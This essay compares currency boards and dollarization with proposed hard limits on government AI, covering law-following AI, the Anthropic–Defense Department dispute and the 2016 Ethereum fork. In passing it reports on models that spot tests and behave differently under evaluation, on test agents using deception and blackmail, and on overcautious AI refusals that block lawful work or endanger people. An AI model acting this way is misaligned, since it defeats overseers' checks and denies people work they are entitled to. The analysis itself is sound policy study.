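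Average pay fell by about 5 percent in Estonia in 2009 and by somewhat more in Lithuania over two years. Lithuania's government cut public salaries and pensions. Bulgaria had a milder recession and froze public pay, but average wages kept rising, so more of the adjustment came through job losses. Unemployment there rose from under 6 percent in 2008 to more than 12 percent in 2013.

Despite these losses, depositors in all three countries kept their money, and the governments did not default or rewrite private contracts. Public debt in 2008 was about 5 percent of output in Estonia and about 15 percent in the other two, so the governments could still borrow or draw on savings while tax revenue fell. Banks based in Sweden and elsewhere in the European Union owned most of the local banking system and largely kept funding their subsidiaries. Sweden's central bank also offered Estonia's central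 bank a credit line in 2009.

The prospect of joining the euro gave voters a reason to accept the cuts. Estonia tightened its budget in 2009 partly to qualify for entry, and it received approval the following year. Argentina's government had asked for similar sacrifices to preserve a currency board that offered no relief later. It is uncertain whether devaluation would have hurt the Baltic states less, because many households and firms had debts in euros.

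A currency board requires budget discipline but cannot enforce it. Bulgaria's public debt was close to a year's output when it set up its board. According to Falagiarda and colleagues, it then recorded budget surpluses in 13 of 27 years, and by 2024 its debt was 23.8 percent of output. They attribute this to the discipline needed to keep the board credible. Argentina needed the same discipline under convertibility, but its debt rose even during the boom. European budget rules and memories of the 1996–97 collapse probably helped Bulgaria as well. Falagiarda and colleagues warn that pressure to spend could grow now that the board is gone.

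### Ecuador dollarizes during a default

Ecuador began from a much worse position. Floods, cheap oil and bank failures had brought its economy close to collapse by 1999. That March the government froze bank deposits, and in the autumn it defaulted on its foreign bonds. The price of a dollar rose from about 7,000 sucres to 25,000 in a year. On 9 January 2000 President Jamil Mahuad announced that the dollar would replace the sucre at 25,000 to one. Protesters and army officers removed him from office twelve days later, but his successor, Gustavo Noboa, kept the plan, and Congress passed it into law.

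At 25,000 sucres to the dollar, the central bank had enough reserves to buy back the cash in circulation. The low rate also made Ecuadorian wages and goods very cheap in dollars. Prices rose by more than 90 percent in 2000, even though the country was giving up its own money, because they were catching up with prices abroad. Inflation did not fall below 10 percent until 2002. The sucre's collapse had ruined many savers, but because of it Ecuador did not need years of falling prices, as Argentina did.

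Savers brought money back to the banks as the government lifted the freeze. They no longer had to fear that a devaluation would destroy the value of their deposits, although their bank might still fail. Higher oil prices and money sent home by emigrants also helped the recovery, so dollarization was not its only cause.

Later governments in Ecuador loosened dollarization without abolishing it. Rafael Correa, an economist who had criticized dollarization, was president from 2007 to 2017. A 2014 law allowed the central bank to finance the government, and the bank also launched its own electronic money. The central bank could not print dollars, but it held commercial banks' reserves. When it used them to buy government debt, the banks' dollars were replaced by claims on the Treasury. Argentina had weakened its banks' reserves in much the same way in 2001. Ecuador ended the electronic money scheme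 in 2018, and a 2021 law barred the central bank from lending to the government and required it to rebuild its backing for bank reserves.

Dollarization has not kept Ecuador from defaulting. In December 2008 Correa's government stopped paying bonds that it called illegitimate, although it had the money. In 2020 a government hit by the pandemic and low oil prices restructured about 17 billion dollars of debt. A government that cannot raise the dollars it has to pay is short of money whatever currency its citizens use. But Ecuador kept the dollar through both defaults, whereas in Argentina fear of default had led people to fear that the peso would be devalued.

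The need for internal deflation also remains. When oil prices fell and the dollar rose in 2014 and 2015, Colombia's peso lost about two fifths of its dollar value. Ecuadorian producers, who compete with Colombian ones, could match the depreciation only by cutting their costs. Ecuador's government temporarily taxed imports to hold down the external deficit, and output shrank in 2016.

### Panama, El Salvador and Zimbabwe

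Panama also stopped paying foreign creditors in the 1980s, long after adopting the dollar. In 1988 the United States tried to force out its ruler, Manuel Noriega, by freezing Panamanian funds and blocking payments. Banks closed for weeks, and output fell by more than a tenth. Panama had nothing to devalue, but it depended on access to the US payment system. It has kept the dollar since, helped by an economy built around the canal and international banking.

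The United States is El Salvador's largest export market, so the dollar suits its trade better than it suited Argentina's. Most Salvadoran emigrants also live there, and the money they send home supports many families. In 2021 the government made bitcoin legal tender alongside the dollar, but few people used it for payments, and in 2025 the government stopped requiring businesses to accept it. In 2022 investors expected the government to default on its dollar bonds. It did not default, and the fear that it would caused no run on the currency.

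Zimbabwe is the clearest case of a government undoing dollarization. Hyperinflation had made its currency worthless by late 2008, and in early 2009 the government let people use the US dollar and other foreign money instead. Inflation stopped almost at once. For several years the government spent roughly what it collected, because it could neither print money nor borrow much. After 2013 it ran large deficits and financed many of them through the central bank, which credited commercial banks with dollars it did not have.

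A teacher in Zimbabwe could receive her salary in her bank account in dollars, but her bank had no dollar notes to give her. In 2016 the central bank issued "bond notes" that it declared equal to US dollars, but they soon traded for less. In February 2019 the government redefined these notes and bank balances as a separate currency, converting most domestic dollar deposits and debts at one to one. The new currency started trading at 2.5 to the US dollar and kept falling. In June the government banned foreign money in most local transactions, and annual inflation passed 500 percent by the end of the year. The government allowed dollar payments again in 2020, and Zimbabweans still make most of their purchases in dollars, even though it launched another currency in 2024.

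Zimbabwe's government created unbacked dollars inside the banking system and only later admitted that they were unbacked, so it never had to hand people a new currency and persuade them to accept it. A government that gives up its national currency can therefore still create money if it controls a central bank in which commercial banks must keep their reserves.

### The five points compared

The table places these cases next to Argentina's, each at the time when its regime began or faced its hardest test.

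| Case | Reserves | Public debt | Wages and prices | Trade with the anchor country | Exit planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 2001 | Shrinking | 62% of output, mostly in foreign currency | Prices fell slowly | Small | No |
| Hong Kong, 1998 | Very large | Almost none | Prices fell, pay barely did | Modest | No |
| Estonia and Lithuania, 2008 | Covered the monetary base | About 5% and 15% of output | Pay fell | Large | Euro, since 2004 |
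| Bulgaria, 2008 | Covered the monetary base | About 15% of output | Pay rose, jobs disappeared | Large | Euro, since 2007 |
| Ecuador, 2000 | Small | In default | Prices rose after a deep devaluation | Large | No |
| Zimbabwe, 2009 | Almost none | In arrears | Prices had restarted in dollars | Small | Return to a national currency, no date |

Low public debt most clearly distinguishes the currency boards that survived a severe shock, since all of their governments owed little. Trade with the anchor country matters less than theory suggests, because Hong Kong's board has lasted even though Hong Kong trades mostly with mainland China rather than the United States. The plan to adopt the euro explains how the European boards ended better than it explains why they survived, although it probably made the recessions of 2009 easier to bear. There are too few cases to weigh the five points separately,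 and the governments with low debt also had other advantages, such as foreign banks willing to keep lending.

In the dollarized countries, by contrast, the outcome depended on whether the government could turn bank reserves into loans to itself. Ecuador kept the dollar despite two further defaults, but Zimbabwe's arrangement failed when the government used the banks to finance its deficits. The same danger helped to destroy convertibility in Argentina.

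### Argentina's debate since 2023

Javier Milei promised to replace the peso with the dollar when he ran for president of Argentina in 2023. After he won, his government devalued the peso instead. According to The Rio Times' *Argentina Banking and Currency Explained* (2026), the official price of a dollar rose from 366.45 to 800.50 pesos within two days in December 2023, then climbed on a controlled schedule. In April 2025, with a new $20 billion IMF loan, the government removed most limits on individuals buying dollars and let the peso float between 1,000 and 1,400 per dollar. The band's limits moved apart by 1 percent a month.

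The government insisted it would not change the band. But before the legislative elections of October 2025, nervous Argentines bought dollars, and the central bank had to sell reserves at the upper limit. The US Treasury offered a 20-billion-dollar credit line. Argentina used 2.5 billion dollars of it and repaid that amount in December. That month the central bank announced that the limits would follow inflation instead from January 2026, a reversal described in Independent en Español's *Argentina da un giro a su régimen de flotación cambiaria*. The central bank could change the limits with a press conference because the band is an ordinary policy, not a hard peg.

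At the start of December 2026 the band ran from about 698 to 1,991 pesos, and a dollar cost 1,618, according to La Nación's *A cuánto puede subir el dólar en diciembre 2026 sin intervención* (2026). The peso could therefore lose a good deal more value before the central bank had to defend it. But prices rose 26.3 percent in the first ten months of the year, while the dollar gained only 10.3 percent by late November. As a result, a dollar buys about 13 percent less in Argentina, according to a calculation in The Rio Times' *Argentine Peso Slides Past 1,600 per Dollar* (2026). The same kind of real appreciation hurt exporters under convertibility.

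Milei says he did not dollarize because people do not want it. In El Cronista's *Milei explicó por qué no avanzó con la dolarización*, he points out that Argentines may now make payments in dollars but mostly choose pesos. Rental advertisements in Buenos Aires support his claim. According to La Nación's *La dolarización que no fue*, 66.5 percent were priced in dollars in the third quarter of 2023, compared with 25.4 percent more recently. But Argentines save in dollars even though they spend pesos, as they did in the 1990s. Foreign-currency deposits grew from 3.2 percent of output in 2023 to 4.9 percent in 2025, and households bought a net 3.5 billion dollars in October 2026 alone.

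A shortage of dollars is at least as good an explanation. To dollarize, the central bank would have to buy back the monetary base, which was 4.2 percent of output at the end of 2025. The bank's projections, reported in El Mostrador's *Argentina se apresta a estrenar una nueva fase en el programa monetario* (2026), imply that 1 percent of output is about 7 billion dollars, so the base came to roughly 29 billion. Private analysts put the central bank's net reserves, after subtracting what it owed, at minus 15.7 billion. It bought another 16.3 billion dollars by 24 November 2026, but gross reserves rose by less than half that because dollars also flowed out. The government could buy back the base with fewer dollars by choosing a much weaker exchange rate, as Ecuador did, but wages and peso savings would lose value.

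Supporters of dollarization still hope to revive the plan. Falcone (2026), in *Dolarización*, argues that it would have protected wages and savings and prevented the turmoil before the 2025 elections. Ecuador's experience supports his argument about the currency run. If Argentina dollarized before its 2027 presidential election, savers would have no pesos to sell ahead of the vote. But the government would still have dollar bonds to repay from 9 January, and exporters would still need lower costs if the dollar rose.

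## What hard limits on a government's AI have been proposed or tried?

Convertibility limited what Argentina's government could do with money. Lawyers and AI companies have proposed limits on what a government can do with its own AI, such as a system that refuses an illegal order from a minister. The four main designs are a rule translated into code, a model trained to refuse, a supplier's contract terms and a restriction in hardware. Training and contracts already limit some of the AI systems that governments use. In 2026 the US Defense Department tested the contractual limits by demanding that Anthropic drop two restrictions on the use of its AI model, Claude.

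### Officials who can refuse

A president who wants to spy on political opponents needs analysts to search records and technicians to tap phones. Any of them can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. Officials have often obeyed illegal orders, but the president has to find enough people who will, and each is a possible witness. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out computer tasks with little supervision, could do much of this work instead.

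In *Law-Following AI*, O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) call agents that serve a person or body without regard to the law "AI henchmen". They argue that a government staffed largely by AI henchmen would be much more prone to abuse and tyranny.

Courts can punish illegal acts afterwards, but this is a weaker check on governments than on private firms. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point to legal immunities, governments that pay damages on behalf of their officials, and the prospect of a pardon. Human officials still fear prison, disgrace and hostile questions from legislators, but an AI agent built only to do what its principal wants does not. The more than forty scholars at the workshop, held in Cambridge in August 2025, disagreed about how well liability would control private companies' agents, but few disputed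 that it would deter a government's AI agents less than its human officials.

### Four kinds of limit

A rule in code is a condition that the software checks before it acts. A police search tool might open a person's phone records only if the request includes a warrant number. Whoever maintains the software can delete the condition in minutes, and outsiders won't notice unless they can inspect the code. The drone maker DJI, whose customers include police forces, programmed its drones not to fly near airports and other sensitive sites. In January 2025 it replaced the block in the United States with a warning that pilots can dismiss.

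A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests. These refusals depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, so nobody can remove them by deleting a line. Training a replacement model may take months. But anyone with a copy of the weights can weaken the refusals with a modest amount of further training, and only careful testing will reveal the change.

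A supplier's contract can forbid certain uses, but it is not a hard-coded limit, because its terms do not stop an official who ignores them. The supplier has to find out about the breach and then withdraw the service or sue. The supplier and the government can also change the terms whenever they agree, and if the contract is secret, the public may never learn of the change.

Engineers can design a chip that runs only programs an approved body has digitally signed. Whoever holds the signing key can almost immediately change what the chip allows. A government without the key might have to replace its chips to change the limits, which takes far longer and leaves purchasing records. A chip can check who signed a program, but not whether a search of somebody's email is legal. US nuclear weapons have had coded locks since the 1960s. The locks stop a crew from arming a weapon without authorization,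 but they do not restrain the president, whose government controls the codes.

| Design | Who can change it | How fast | How visibly | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in code | Whoever maintains the software | Minutes to days | Hidden from anyone who can't inspect the code | Yes, widely in ordinary software |
| Model trained to refuse | The developer, or anyone with the weights | Days to months | Only testing reveals it | Yes, in most commercial models |
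| Contract terms | Both parties, or the government alone by changing supplier | Days to months | Often secret unless one side objects | Yes, in government contracts |
| Hardware | Whoever holds the key or replaces the chips | At once with the key, perhaps years without it | New chips leave records, a new signature may not | For limits on a state's AI, only on paper |

### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, to refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them. They call such agents law-following AI. The agents would also have to avoid illegal means of carrying out a lawful order. If a detective asked an agent to find a suspect's address, it could search public records but not break into the suspect's email account.

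The proposal concerns future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. It would impose a broad set of legal duties directly on these agents, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, without giving them the rights of a person.

The plan, as Hernandez Delgado (2025) summarizes it in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, could be enforced before deployment by requiring a government to obtain a certificate that an agent complies well enough with the law. Lighter versions would only require developers to publish test results or document their safeguards. Courts could also hold that contracts and official acts are void if an agent brought them about illegally. The plan includes restrictions built into chips only as a supplement.

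Earlier legal writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few fixed rules into code before a system went into use. They assumed that computers could not interpret open-textured law, whose words require judgement in each new case, such as a ban on "unreasonable" searches. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this assumption out of date because AI models can already read statutes and court decisions directly. A future agent could also track changes in the law and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

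In the police search tool, the coded rule accepts any request that has a warrant number, even if the warrant names somebody else. It also blocks a lawful emergency search for a kidnapped child, because the request has no warrant number. A model that reads the warrant and the law could handle both cases correctly. But an official might persuade the model that a false emergency is real, while argument can't change what the coded rule does. An inspector can also read the coded rule and know what it will do, which is impossible with a model's weights. Interpretation therefore gives up some certainty for flexibility, much as an escape clause does in a monetary rule.

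Developers could instead train agents to follow moral values that no user can override. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues prefer training them to follow the law, because elected legislatures write much of it, it comes from a small number of recognized texts, and it is usually more precise than moral principles. Courts can also settle disagreements about what it means.

AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law, so part of the idea is in use. The certificates and the legal duties for agents have only been proposed.

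### Can anyone build it?

A law-following agent has to know what the law requires, and models were improving quickly at this at the time of the workshop. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while the company's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But exams mostly test knowledge of settled law. An agent could also judge an action by predicting what a court would decide, but such predictions are least reliable for new kinds of surveillance or policing, which no court has considered.

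The workshop also discussed what could go wrong if the agents did obey. People accept many laws partly because officials do not always enforce them, and agents that followed every rule strictly would remove that leniency. Developers would have to decide whether an agent should follow a statute's wording or its purpose. An agent might also learn to treat people differently by sex or another protected trait, for instance by refusing a man's request that it would grant if a woman made it.

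A government must also settle whose reading of the law its AI agent follows. If the agent defers to the government's lawyers, a president can appoint lawyers who will approve the order, but if the agent overrules them, an AI model is deciding what elected officials may do.

Hernandez Delgado accepts the legal part of the proposal but doubts the technical part. Spain and the United Kingdom already have legal entities that bear duties without being persons. A British authorised unit trust, for example, is an investment fund with its own pool of assets and a regulator that can suspend it. An AI agent could have a similar status, with money set aside to pay fines. But nobody can reliably make a model obey the law, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge.

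Hernandez Delgado thinks the main danger is "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law under evaluation and breaks it when supervision weakens. In experiments in 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues found that capable models could recognize a test and adjust their behaviour to pass it. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, agents used deception and blackmail without being told to, and often disobeyed explicit prohibitions. These situations were artificial, so they do not show how often an agent would do this in ordinary work, but they do weaken the case for relying on a certificate.

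An agent that passes 1,000 independent tests without a violation could still commit around 3,000 violations in a million tasks, because the usual 95 percent upper confidence limit for its violation rate is about 0.3 percent. This limit holds only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Hernandez Delgado therefore recommends a benchmark designed to catch agents that obey only in some contexts, along with monitoring agents after deployment and restricting what they can do.

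Hernandez Delgado also questions whether law is an easier target than moral values. An agent trained on the letter of the law may find a harmful action that the wording permits. To follow the spirit of the law, it has to work out what the law is for, which requires the moral and social judgement its designers hoped to avoid. This objection is stronger for vague laws than for clear ones, such as the ban on forging a judge's signature, which an agent can recognize with little moral insight.

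### Anthropic and the Defense Department

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the limits on both versions. For commercial customers, Anthropic trains Claude to behave safely, runs software that can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene, and requires them to accept a usage policy. The monitoring software on Claude Gov could only record risk scores, which Anthropic could not see.

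Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The bans were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do or enforce the bans by technical means.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows surveillance on a scale that existing law was not written to address. He also considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

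On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and gave it three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as an essential supplier.

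Amodei refused in a public statement. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Defense Department and others up to six months to phase them out. He accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Hegseth wrote that the company's true aim was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the supply chain designation and told defence contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

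The two sides disagreed about whether a supplier may restrict a government's use of AI more than the law does. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the department, objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. The case for law-following AI partly supports this view, because its advocates prefer laws made by legislatures to values chosen by companies. A law-following agent would refuse only illegal orders, so it could have met the department's stated demand. But a contract for "all lawful uses" leaves the department to judge whether its own use is lawful, while a law-following agent would judge each order for itself. Such an agent also would not have addressed Amodei's point that surveillance law has gaps.

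Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, also warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic provided evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once delivered, and the department dropped the claim that it could. Michael recalled a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. If that account is right, a commander might have had to wait for Anthropic's permission or break the contract.

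### Two courts, two results

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the California district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and had acted without giving the company a chance to respond. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

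On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national security tasks the department considered authorized. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

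According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. It also relied on earlier instances in which Claude had reportedly refused government requests. In the California case, the government cited a 2025 incident in which the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The majority's reasoning may make trained refusals riskier for a supplier than contract terms, because a supplier that can build in one refusal can build in others.

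Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings before (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The request was still pending in late November.

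For now the department can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the appeals ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael on 20 November saying the department does not use Claude for "war activities". It also cites a CNBC report that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

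Anthropic's refusal made public a disagreement that a quiet change to the contract would have kept private. But the company could not keep its limits in force once the department was willing to leave. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic told the court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The department could turn to other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of the break. In an internal memorandum that became public, Amodei dismissed the safety measures in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor.

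### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals ruling, Trump and executives from six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes it as voluntary. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and nobody can enforce it in court. The accord covers how companies develop and manage their AI and does not limit how the government uses it.

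## Could hard-coded limits on state AI fail as convertibility did?

No government has yet gone through a crisis with AI limits that its own officials could not lift, so there is no direct evidence of how such limits fail. The dispute over Claude comes closest, but the limits at issue there were contract terms. We can still check whether the conditions that broke convertibility would also apply to AI: a shock the rule could not absorb, debts that made leaving more damaging, substitutes for the peso, the lack of an exit plan and a run by depositors.

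### Emergencies the designers did not foresee

Convertibility allowed one exchange rate, whatever happened to Brazil's currency or to foreign lending. A coded limit on AI can be just as inflexible in circumstances its designers did not provide for. In their account of the Cambridge workshop, O'Keefe and colleagues describe an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and endangers the allied troops relying on it. They think such excessive caution could be catastrophic. They also mention that automatically enforcing European data protection law across the internet would impose rules that regulators seldom apply.

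The exchange rate affected almost every price in Argentina, so any large shock put pressure on it. A limit on AI comes under similar pressure only when an emergency calls for the forbidden act. It is hard to think of an emergency in which a government's AI would need to forge a judge's signature, but many could require it to spend money early or search a phone without a warrant. Limits on AI share convertibility's weakness if they forbid things that governments sometimes legitimately need to do.

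### Dependence on the system

Argentine households borrowed dollars because they trusted the parity, and each loan made ending it more harmful. With a hard-coded limit on AI, a government would depend mainly on the system that contains the limit rather than on the limit itself. Under a July 2025 contract, Claude became the first frontier model (one of the most capable available) on classified US government networks, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that it was widely embedded in military platforms by March 2026. Swapping one model for another on such a network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Retraining the people who have learned to rely on the old model takes much longer.

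Officials who cannot do without an AI system and cannot remove its limit have to accept the limit. Their dependence also makes it more dangerous if the system refuses a task, because an agency that has dismissed its human staff has nobody to take over.

Citizens could also come to rely on the limit. Suppose small traders give a tax agency complete records because its AI cannot pass them to the police. If a later government lifts the limit, the traders who trusted it most have the most to lose. Argentine borrowers who relied on convertibility were in a similar position, but their bankruptcies also hurt the government, which lost tax revenue and had to compensate banks. A government that lifts a limit on surveillance may gain from doing so, and the harm to the traders will not deter it.

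### Ways around the limit

Argentine provinces that could not issue pesos paid their employees in patacones and other bonds that circulated as money. Similarly, an agency whose AI refuses a task could give the task to a contractor with an unrestricted model, or to its own staff. The limit would stay in force, but it would protect people less as the agency shifted more tasks this way.

England's Stuart kings got around Parliament's control of taxation in a comparable way. *The paradox of power* (Mechanick 2026) retells the story from a 1989 article by Douglass North and Barry Weingast. The kings demanded "forced loans", which did not need Parliament's consent because they were not officially taxes. In 1604 and 1605 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for a year, and in December 1609 it still owed £20,363.

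A substitute for a restricted AI may be harder to notice than the patacones were. Patacones worked only because shopkeepers accepted them, so everyone knew they existed. An agency can switch to another model without public acceptance, and it can classify the switch. To prevent such substitution, the law would have to forbid the act itself, whoever or whatever performs it, and auditors would have to look beyond the restricted system.

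### No reserves to exhaust and no depositors to run

Each peso that a frightened saver exchanged in 2001 took a dollar from the central bank's reserves. Enforcing a prohibition in an AI doesn't deplete any such reserve, so an AI that refuses 10,000 illegal orders today can refuse another 10,000 tomorrow.

Repeated attempts can still defeat a model whose refusals are imperfect. If each attempt to talk it round has a 0.1 percent chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is

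1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63 percent

Operators can reduce this risk by recording refused requests and locking out anyone who keeps trying. The risk comes from flaws in the model, whereas a currency board can lose its reserves even if its rules have no flaws.

An AI limit has no reserves to run out, which is also a drawback when the limit is doing harm. Convertibility ended because the government ran out of dollars, and Congress could then repeal the law within days. Repealing the law behind an AI limit does not change a model's weights or the chips in a data centre, so the limit may still apply after the legislature has decided it should not.

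A run on an AI limit is also hard to imagine. Depositors run because those who leave first get their money and those who wait may not. Nobody holds such a claim on a limit. The nearest equivalent is competition among suppliers. If an AI company expects its rivals to accept contracts without restrictions, it loses business by refusing one, without preventing anything. The D.C. Circuit's decision on Anthropic adds to the pressure. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. States might also drop limits on military AI because they expect their enemies to do so. Either process could spread, but probably over months or years rather than days.

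Nobody would start a run on an AI limit, so governments have less reason to avoid planning an exit. IMF staff kept quiet about leaving the peg partly because a leak could have brought it down. A legislature can debate in public how to suspend an AI limit, although publishing the procedure may also teach a dishonest official how to trigger a suspension. The law-following AI proposal leaves much of this planning for later. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the first policies to be flawed and hope that courts and legislatures will repair them in the usual way. This can work only if someone can change the deployed systems after the law changes.

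### Two kinds of failure

A hard-coded limit can fail by holding through an emergency, when people suffer because it prevents the AI from acting. It can also fail if the government replaces the whole system to escape one limit and removes all the others in the process.

The Defense Department said it was concerned that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an active operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The court found the concern reasonable, citing Claude's earlier refusals and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would breach its terms. The court's finding is weak evidence about how often a model would refuse in combat, since the court needed to decide only whether the department's judgement was reasonable.

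The department responded by dropping Claude altogether, which resembled the other kind of failure. The dispute concerned two contract terms, but a department that drops Claude also loses all the other refusals Anthropic trained into the model. Other models have their own, but a buyer angry about restrictions is unlikely to choose the strictest model.

Making a limit harder to lift can turn a failure of the first kind into one of the second. Suppose a system contains ten limits and an emergency makes one harmful. If officials can suspend that one, the other nine remain. If they can only replace the whole system, they will put up with the harm until it is worse than replacing the system, and then lose all ten limits. Neut and Velasco found a similar pattern in their model of debt, where a government has to devalue more after breaking a strict rule than after breaking a lax one.

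### An invented case: the relief agency that cannot pay

In a hypothetical country, the disaster relief agency uses AI agents to make all its payments and has dismissed most of its finance staff. To protect the legislature's control of public money, engineers have built the agents so that they cannot spend anything the legislature has not voted for.

An earthquake destroys much of the capital. The agency needs 10 million dollars a day for food and shelter and has 40 million in approved money, enough for four days. Not enough legislators can reach the capital for a lawful vote until day 26. For the 21 days from day 5 to day 25, the agents refuse to pay out the 210 million that survivors need, even though every legislator would have voted for it. Human finance officers might have paid and asked the legislature to approve the spending later.

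On day 8 the relief minister could instead buy a system that pays whenever a minister orders it to. Survivors would get their money, but the old system also blocked payments to ministers' relatives and sent the auditors a copy of each transaction. By the time the legislature met, it would have lost these safeguards as well as its control of spending.

Now suppose there was no earthquake. The president has sent soldiers to keep legislators out of the building, and he wants money to pay the soldiers. The agents again refuse because there has been no vote, and this time the limit is working as intended. A simple exception for times when the legislature cannot meet would help the earthquake's survivors, but it would also reward the president for keeping legislators out.

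### The Ethereum fork of 2016

People have overridden a rule in code that was supposed to be final. This happened on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared record of transactions that thousands of computers keep and check. Ethereum also runs programs called smart contracts, which hold and pay out its currency, ether, by fixed rules. In April 2016 a group of smart contracts called The DAO began to collect ether from investors, who could vote on which projects to fund. In June somebody exploited a flaw in one of the contracts and took ether worth about $50 million.

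Kiffer, Levin and Mislove (2017), in *Stick a fork in it*, explain that the flaw was in The DAO rather than in Ethereum, so the thief's transactions were valid under Ethereum's rules. Some users argued the rules had to stand because "code is law". Others thought letting the theft stand would destroy trust in Ethereum, and proposed a hard fork, a change to the software that makes new records incompatible with the old version.

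In *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), the Ethereum Foundation announced that neither it nor any other single body could decide whether to fork. An online poll that weighted votes by the ether each voter held would determine the default setting in Geth, a widely used version of the Ethereum software. The count took place 26,000 blocks before the fork, which left users about four days to prepare at Ethereum's target of one block every 14 seconds. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) gives the result as more than 85 percent in favour.

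On 20 July the new software moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which The DAO's investors could withdraw their money. Buterin (2016) reported that day in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85 percent of miners, the operators who add new blocks, had followed the change. By then the contract had returned about 4.5 million ether.

The users who objected kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic. Kiffer and colleagues found that it lost roughly 90 percent of its computers at once. The average time between its blocks rose from 14 seconds to more than 1,200, and it needed two days to recover. The split also let attackers copy a payment from one version and repeat it on the other. Ethereum's designers had taken no precautions against a lasting split.

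In September 2016 Ethereum Classic was worth 119 million dollars, according to Fortune (2016). The thief still held about 5 percent of it. The override returned the investors' ether on the main version but left the thief with several million dollars in Ethereum Classic.

This case shows that a rule in code lasts only as long as the people running the software accept it. Participants had no agreed procedure for overriding the rule, so they had to invent one in about a month. Critics complained that influential supporters of the fork had put their own money into The DAO. A government's override would need rules on conflicts of interest before anyone used it.

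Ethereum's users did not come to treat such rescues as routine. In a later informal online poll reported by The Defiant's *Ethereans Reject DAO-Style Hard Fork*, 63 percent of almost 14,600 respondents said that intervention after a hypothetical theft would never be acceptable. People may answer differently when their own money is at stake. Ethereum also differs from a government because the losing side could carry on under the old rules, while citizens who object when a government lifts a limit on its police AI have no separate police force to turn to.

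### Comparing the remedies

The relief agency's designers could have planned for an emergency in several ways:

- Delayed amendment: the supreme court can change the limit, but the change takes effect ten days after the court publishes it.
- Public override: three judges can release up to 10 million dollars a day for 14 days, only for payments to households, and must publish the order.
- Narrow scope: the limit does not apply to the first 100 million dollars of disaster relief each year.
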